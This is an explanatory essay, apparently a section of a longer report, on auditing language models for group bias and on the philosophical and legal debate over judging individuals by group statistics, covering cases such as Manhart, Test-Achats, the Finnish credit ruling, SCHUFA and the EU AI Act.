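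A program that restores groups in the right proportions may not be equally accurate for each group. Suppose a fifth of the original images show cats, the rest show dogs, and the blur hides the species completely. Random draws in those proportions would restore 80 per cent of dogs as dogs but only 20 per cent of cats as cats. Tossing a coin would restore half of each species correctly, but half the output would then be cats. Jalal and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever there is a majority group that the program can't perfectly distinguish from the others. Likewise, survey answers drawn in the right proportions represent a group correctly but not its individual members.

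Auditors can apply multicalibration to a model's confidence in the claims it generates if they can check those claims. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, so its errors cancel out on average. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) extends the idea to individual claims in longer texts. These methods test whether a claim is true, but not whether it was useful to the person who asked.

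### Tests an auditor could run

The paired tests used in hiring audits, which change only a person's group, also work for other decisions. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write 70 decision questions about matters such as loans, visas and rental applications. It varied the person's age, gender and race to make 9,450 prompts, and compared the probability that Claude 2.0, now an old model, would answer "yes". Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people over otherwise identical white men, and younger people over older ones.

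Advice can't be scored by counting "yes" answers, so *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compares linguistic features of the paired answers. Answers to the same prompt vary by chance, so *Position* (2026) recommends controlling the sampling settings and random seeds. An auditor can also collect many answers to each version of the prompt and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) develops this approach for models whose inner workings are hidden.

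A model that gives everyone the same answer passes these tests, and a model that ignores names but judges people by their neighbourhood passes any test that changes only the name. The auditor also needs to keep the group the same and change a relevant fact. In the bank's case, the auditor could give the model two applications from B, one with a perfect payment record and one with three defaults, which a group-average model would treat identically.

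*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, includes a check of whether a model relies on a group label when it lacks evidence and stops when it has evidence. The model is first asked to choose between two people when nothing in the text favours either, so the right answer is "cannot be determined". A second version adds one conclusive fact. For example, an auditor could ask which of two borrowers, one from group A and one from group B, missed a payment, and then add a bank statement showing that it was the borrower from A. A model that names the borrower from B in the first version is guessing from the group, and one that still does so after the statement is added is ignoring the evidence.

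To test open-ended advice, an auditor could give a model detailed questions from ten members of the same group, remove any details that the answers repeat from the questions, and ask raters to match each answer to the person who asked. If the raters do no better than chance, the model has probably given the group generic advice.

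## The moral and legal case for and against judging people by group statistics

Fairness measures can show which groups bear a model's errors, but not whether a person has a complaint when someone judges her by a true statistic about her group. If the statistic were false, she could object that correcting it would have changed the result, but it is harder to say what has gone wrong when it is accurate.

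Philosophers often discuss an incident involving the African American historian John Hope Franklin, which is the main example in Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* (2022). In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin gave a small party at the Cosmos Club in Washington. He was one of the club's first Black members, and most of its attendants were Black. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. The odds may have favoured her assumption that he was an attendant, but most people think she wronged him.

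Franklin told her to ask a uniformed attendant. All the attendants wore uniforms, so she could have seen that he was a guest. The case shows that relying on a sound statistic can be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the fault lay in using the statistic or in overlooking his clothes.

### Schauer's defence of generalising

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends the use of group statistics, within limits, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He calls a generalisation non-spurious if a trait is more common in the group than outside it, even if most members lack the trait. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) includes one of his examples, pit bulls, which made up about 1 per cent of American dogs but caused far more than 1 per cent of the serious harm. Most pit bulls never hurt anyone, but a rule about the breed could still prevent injuries.

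Schauer argues that nobody can judge without generalising. An applicant who asks an employer to look at her own record is asking him to rely on a different generalisation, perhaps that people who stayed ten years in their last job tend to stay in the next one. Liu and Liang (2020) make a similar point about someone who hears one person call another "sweetie" and concludes that they are a couple. This seemingly individual evidence supports the conclusion only because people who use the word that way are usually couples.

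He also thinks discretion is often less fair than a rule. An official who judges each case by intuition gives some facts too much weight and misses others. A formula applied to the relevant facts often predicts reoffending better, costs less and treats similar cases alike. Someone who insists on an individual assessment may therefore get a decision that is less accurate and more easily influenced by the official's prejudices.

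However, the evidence for formulas doesn't support judging people by their demographics alone. Formulas that predict reoffending well usually include previous convictions, which are facts about the person. A formula that used only sex and neighbourhood might predict less accurately than the official. Schauer's argument is a good defence of using statistics rather than intuition, but it gives weaker support for relying on a demographic profile when a personal record is available.

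Generalisations also differ in who bears their errors. If many decision-makers rely on race, the same people lose every time, and this can also happen when many employers use the same model. Schauer accepts part of this objection, arguing that people tend to give traits such as race more weight than the statistics justify, and that banning their use can be sensible even when they have some predictive value.

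### The right to be treated as an individual

For the reasons Schauer gives, a right to be treated as an individual can't forbid every inference from group membership. The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a decision-maker treats someone as an individual by considering all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics about the groups that person belongs to.

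The employer who combined a test score with a group mean would meet this standard, but an employer who ignored either the score or the group mean would not. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that the right doesn't explain what is wrong with statistical discrimination, because someone can respect the right and still discriminate. If a particular practice is wrong, it must be wrong for another reason, such as the harm it does.

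Medicine offers good support for him. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) mention exercise tests for coronary heart disease, which produce more false positives than true ones in young women because so few of them have the disease. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people, and that 10 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women at a certain age have the disease (these numbers are invented). After a positive result, the chance of disease is

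men: 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09) = 47%

women: 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099) = 7%

If a doctor saw equal numbers of men and women but ignored sex, he would estimate 32 per cent for everyone. He would worry the women needlessly and take the men's results too lightly. Knowing a patient's sex makes his estimate more accurate, which both he and the patient want. Using age and sex to decide whom to invite for a mammogram also leads to evidence about each woman's own body. Group statistics do harm when a doctor uses them as a reason to stop investigating, for instance by dismissing a young woman's chest pain because heart disease is rare at her age.

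Lippert-Rasmussen's standard implies that a bank fails to treat its customers as individuals if it ignores race when race would slightly improve its predictions of default. Most people would say this of a bank that used race. He can reply that the phrase "treating people as individuals" is misleading, but then his standard doesn't describe what many people are objecting to when they use the phrase.

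The standard also depends on what information counts as reasonably available. A lender who never asks about income could say he didn't have the information, while one who read his customers' private messages would treat them more fully as individuals. The standard therefore needs a separate account of what a decision-maker ought to find out or leave alone.

### How people shape their own lives

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson gives part of such an account in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). He agrees that the requirement doesn't rule out generalising, but connects it to autonomy, a person's capacity to shape her own life through her choices.

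His account has two conditions. The decision-maker must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how the person has used her autonomy. If the judgement concerns her choices, the decision-maker must also not reach it in a way that belittles her ability to make them.

*Differences That Make a Difference*, a discussion of computational profiling, describes an ambitious, well-qualified young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children. She might tell an employer, "Don't judge me by my group!" Eidelson's first condition requires the employer to consider what she has done so far, such as moving to another city for a promotion. The second requires him not to treat motherhood as something that will happen to her regardless of what she chooses. He may still think that some applicants like her will leave.

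The account also fits Franklin's case. The woman overlooked visible signs that he was a guest, and so also overlooked the choices and achievements that had brought him to the club.

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that decision-makers can draw racial inferences without being disrespectful, and that respect can even require them to. It might do so, for example, when someone's achievements are more impressive in light of the obstacles that members of her group tend to face.

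Many of the traits people predict from group statistics are not chosen, which is a difficulty for the view that such predictions wrong people by overlooking their choices. How long a woman lives depends partly on her habits, but also on her genes and on luck. If an insurer overcharges her because women on average live longer, she loses money whether or not the insurer has overlooked any of her choices. The view is also harder to apply to people who have had little chance to choose. For example, a short credit history may reflect poverty more than character.

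In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly rejects the theory that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails to treat people as individuals. She argues that every version of the theory either misses some cases of wrongful stereotyping or fails to explain why they are wrong. Generated pictures and stories are a plausible example of what the theory misses. A hundred pictures of Indians as bearded old men give a false impression of the group, even though nobody has judged a particular Indian.

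### Models with evidence and models without it

A language model can't respect or disrespect anyone in Eidelson's sense, so his account applies to the people who decide what information the model gets and how to use its answers. For example, it would apply to a lender who gives a model an application showing ten years of punctual payments, then uses a recommendation that depends mainly on the applicant's age and district.

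All three philosophers would object to this. Schauer would say that the lender is using a worse predictor when he has a better one, Lippert-Rasmussen that he is ignoring available relevant information, and Eidelson that he is ignoring ten years of the applicant's choices. They would disagree more about facts the applicant didn't choose. If a life insurer's model ignored the long lives of an applicant's parents, Lippert-Rasmussen's standard would still count against the insurer, but Eidelson's first condition would not.

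As with the digital twins, an answer close to the group average doesn't prove that a model neglected evidence. An auditor has to show that the evidence would have improved the prediction.

A model that receives only the applicant's age and district can predict only from group averages, yet none of the three accounts condemns it outright. Schauer would accept the prediction if the statistic were sound and better evidence cost too much. Lippert-Rasmussen's standard permits it because the model used all the available information. Nothing in the model's input falls under Eidelson's first condition, but the second still rules out some ways of reasoning about the applicant's choices.

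The stronger complaint is that the lender did not ask the applicant. Phelps's employer had the excuse that learning about each applicant was expensive. That excuse is much weaker for a company whose chatbot is already talking to the person and can ask, at almost no cost, about her income or whether she wants a short or detailed answer. It is still reasonable when questions are intrusive, answers are unreliable, or nobody could know the answer in advance.

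### Manhart and women's pensions

The last of these exceptions was the central problem in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), because nobody can know how long a particular employee will live. The department paid equal monthly pensions to men and women with the same age, salary and length of service. Its female employees lived a few years longer on average, so their pensions cost more in total. The department therefore made them contribute 14.84 per cent more than comparable men, which reduced their take-home pay.

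The women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids an employer to discriminate against "any individual" because of that individual's sex. Both sides accepted that women live longer on average, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the women. It held that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify an individual to whom the generalization does not apply.

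Many women die younger than the average man. If women lived three years longer on average and lifespans within each sex followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years (invented numbers), this would be true of 38 per cent of women. Sex would explain only about 1 per cent of the variation in lifespan among the department's employees. A woman who died early would have received smaller paychecks throughout her career and nothing in return.

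The department replied that without the extra charge, men would subsidise women. The Court answered that group insurance always involves such subsidies, as when healthy employees subsidise the less healthy and unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones. The Court added that life expectancy also differed by race, but that nobody could reasonably read the law as allowing lower pay on that basis. The department could not claim that it had distinguished people by longevity instead of sex, since sex was the only factor it had used to calculate the difference.

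Chief Justice Warren Burger, who dissented on this part of the case, made the best argument for the department. Employers can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for a job, but they can't test how long she will live. Burger therefore argued that using reliable statistics about women is "to treat them as individually as it is possible to do". Justice Harry Blackmun also thought it unrealistic to demand individual analysis from insurance. Their argument is close to Lippert-Rasmussen's, since the department had used the available information.

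The ruling replaced an average for each sex with an average for everyone, not with individual assessments. If the average man's pension cost $100 a month to fund and the average woman's $114.84, equal contributions would be about $102.50, assuming equal salaries. Men would pay 2.5 per cent more than before and women about 11 per cent less, but contributions would still be based on an average lifespan. The decision is therefore better understood as a limit on which groups' averages an employer may use than as a ban on averages.

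The U.S. Supreme Court refused to order refunds, however, because administrators could reasonably have believed that such plans were lawful and large repayments might endanger pension funds. It also said that employers could give each retiree an equal sum to buy a pension on the open market, where insurers might still offer women less per month. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court held that employers could not offer a choice of insurers that all paid women less per month.

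The "simple test" in Manhart is whether the employer would have treated the person differently if their sex had been different. Hiring audits that change only the name or sex on a résumé apply nearly the same test. The test also protects men, so an employer who follows a language model's advice may have a legal problem if the model favours a woman over an otherwise identical man.

### Test-Achats and insurance premiums

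The European Union applied a similar rule to private insurance, though for different reasons. A 2004 directive barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums in new contracts after 21 December 2007. But member states could exempt types of insurance in which sex was a determining risk factor, if accurate data supported the difference. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance.

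Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, and two men challenged the Belgian law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, defended the exemption by arguing that men and women might present different risks. If they did, treating them differently would be consistent with equal treatment, which requires the same treatment only for people in comparable situations.

In March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. It held that whether situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law. The directive's purpose was equal premiums, and different premiums were allowed only as an exemption, so the court reasoned that men and women were already comparable under the directive. An exemption without a time limit worked against that purpose and was incompatible with the ban on sex discrimination in the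 EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

This reasoning is narrower than Manhart's. The court objected that the legislature had set a goal and then allowed member states to disregard it indefinitely. It didn't rule that a true generalisation about sex can never justify a different price. A law that had treated the sexes as non-comparable from the start would have raised a harder question.

In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (Kokott, 2010), Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the court, accepted that insurers may assess risk by group, since exact predictions about individuals are often impossible. But she argued that they may not use sex as a stand-in for other factors. Life expectancy also depends on work, diet, smoking and social conditions, which are harder for insurers to record and check, but she wrote that convenience did not justify using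 sex instead.

Kokott compared sex with race, arguing that it would be unacceptable to set health premiums by skin colour even if skin colour predicted the risk of skin cancer. She treated age differently because it changes. That difference matters, since a driver who pays more at 20 can expect to pay less at 40, while a man who pays more because of his sex may do so all his life. But age may still predict risk poorly in some cases, and a careful 20-year-old may still have a legitimate complaint.

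### The Finnish credit decision

Lenders have a much weaker excuse than insurers for judging people by group statistics, because a lender can ask applicants about their income and debts, while nobody knows when an insurer's customer will die. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland who tried to buy building materials online in July 2015. Svea Ekonomi, a credit company, refused him a loan.

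The man had no record of missed payments in the company's files or in the national credit register. Svea Ekonomi didn't ask about his income or finances. It used an outside service that scored him by his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. The service gave each group points according to how common poor credit records were among its members. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. This is prediction from group averages with a cut-off, as in the example of the bank that knew only its applicants' groups.

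On 21 March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened a €100,000 fine if it continued. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the tribunal classed it as direct multiple discrimination, meaning that several protected traits counted against him openly and in combination. The company could still calculate a statistical score, but could not use it to refuse credit without information about the person's own credit history. The company announced an appeal but never filed one, so the decision is final.

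AlgorithmWatch also reports the tribunal's view that nobody could infer someone's ability to repay from where they live, even statistically. That claim is stronger than necessary, and repayment rates often do differ between places. The objection to the lender holds even if the statistics were sound, because it chose not to ask for better evidence and the evidence it had, a record without defaults, was in his favour.

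Of the three decisions, this one fits the philosophical accounts best. The man's finances were relevant and easy to find out, so Svea Ekonomi failed Lippert-Rasmussen's test on any sensible reading of "reasonably available". The company also didn't consider how he had managed his money, which is the sort of fact that matters in Eidelson's account. Schauer could object that a group score costs less than an investigation, and the company did cite economic reasons. But asking a few questions about income on a form would hardly have made online credit impractical.

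Kirsi Pimiä, then Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, said other lenders appeared to use similar scores. The applicant was a man who spoke the majority language, and she saw the case as proof that anyone can suffer discrimination, according to a statement published by Equinet.

### Rules on automated decisions

Discrimination law is concerned with why a decision went against someone, whereas Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is concerned with how the organisation made it. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

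Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as race, religion or health, must meet stricter conditions, but sex and age do not count as especially sensitive.

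The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) reports a separate case in which the Finnish privacy regulator objected to the company's upper age limit for credit. The regulator held that age alone doesn't describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay. It also classed the online service as automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR and ordered the company to explain the logic of its decisions to the applicant who had complained.

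In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice made it much harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by producing only a score and leaving the decision to someone else. A lender had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal how it weighted the data, which it regarded as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

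The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could not get the score explained, because the lender didn't know how it worked and the agency that did know would not count as having made a decision. The same reasoning could apply to a language model that ranks job applicants for an employer who almost always follows the ranking. That would probably remain true even if an employee approved each result without looking at it.

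Article 22 of the GDPR lets people add evidence about themselves, which can help them challenge a prediction based on group averages. But it doesn't require the original prediction to use such evidence, and most people won't contest a decision unless they suspect something is wrong. A human reviewer who sees only the same demographic profile can do no better than the model.

These rules may change. In 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). EU institutions were still working on the changes a month later (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026), so the existing Article 22 still applies in early December 2026.

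### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates systems according to their use. Its high-risk uses include hiring, credit assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Companies that build systems for these uses will have to check their training data for biases, use sufficiently representative data, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. Companies that use the systems will have to monitor how they work, among other duties.

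These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. Until then, someone rejected by a hiring model has to rely on discrimination law and the GDPR.

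Most of the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and a few concern judging people by profile. One forbids using AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Another forbids, with some exceptions, systems that sort people by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation.

The amending law did make one relevant change immediately. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. An auditor can't compare how a model treats different ethnic groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to them, and privacy law restricts the use of that information.

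Even when the high-risk duties apply, they may not stop a model from using group averages to make predictions, because it can learn each group's true average from perfectly representative data. The accuracy requirement could help if regulators measure accuracy within groups as well as overall.

### Where the law still permits group pricing

European and US law both forbid using some group averages and allow using others. After the Test-Achats ruling, the European Commission explained in its guidelines that EU law still allowed insurers to set premiums by age and disability. Insurers could also use sex to calculate their total reserves, as long as this didn't lead to different premiums for individual men and women.

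Insurers could use factors that correlate with sex if those factors predicted risk in their own right. A motor insurer could charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average. But it could not set prices by a driver's height or weight, because these would mainly serve as a substitute for sex. This distinction matters for language models because they can learn hundreds of such substitutes from ordinary text. A company that removes sex from the prompt will still have to show that whatever the model uses instead predicts risk in its own right.

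An insurer could also treat the same medical fact differently for men and women. For example, it could charge a woman extra for a family history of breast cancer but not a man with the same history. Under the directive, men and women are not in comparable situations when differences in their health care result from physical differences between the sexes. This is why the law allows the heart test in the earlier example.

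Women live longer than men on average, and US and EU law differ most sharply on when pension terms may reflect this. In the United States, the Manhart and Norris rulings bar employers from offering women worse pension terms, but do not stop insurers from using sex to set terms for people who buy their own pensions. In the EU, insurers must offer individual buyers the same terms regardless of sex, but the European Commission took the view in 2011 that workplace pension schemes could still set different benefits for men and women if actuarial data justified it.

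American rules also vary by product. Under the Affordable Care Act, health insurers in the individual market may charge older adults up to three times as much as younger ones, but may not charge women more than men. Legislatures and courts have mostly decided whose risks other people should share trait by trait and market by market, not by applying a general principle about accurate statistics.

### Outputs outside these rules

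All of these rules concern how someone has treated a particular person, and much of what generative models produce involves no such person. A simulated survey respondent has no rights under Article 22 because she isn't real. The simulation gets the views of real women wrong, but the model made no decision about any one of them. If the health authority in the opening example chose its services based on a flattened survey, a patient might be able to challenge that choice under other laws, but the inaccurate simulation would not by itself break the rules on automated decisions.

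Stories and pictures are even harder for the law to cover. The 2004 directive doesn't apply to the content of media and advertising, as the Commission notes in its guidelines. An image generator can therefore depict every nurse as a woman without breaking the rule that forbids insurers from charging women more. A law against such pictures would also raise questions about free expression, unlike a law about premiums.

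Advice lies in between. Suppose a chatbot gives the retired nurse a simplified answer about her medicines because it has inferred her age and sex. Unless the answer has serious consequences, it probably isn't a decision with significant effects under Article 22. The directive does cover services offered to the public, so she could argue that the company gave her worse service because she is a woman. To prove it, she would need to know what the chatbot would have told a man who asked the same question.
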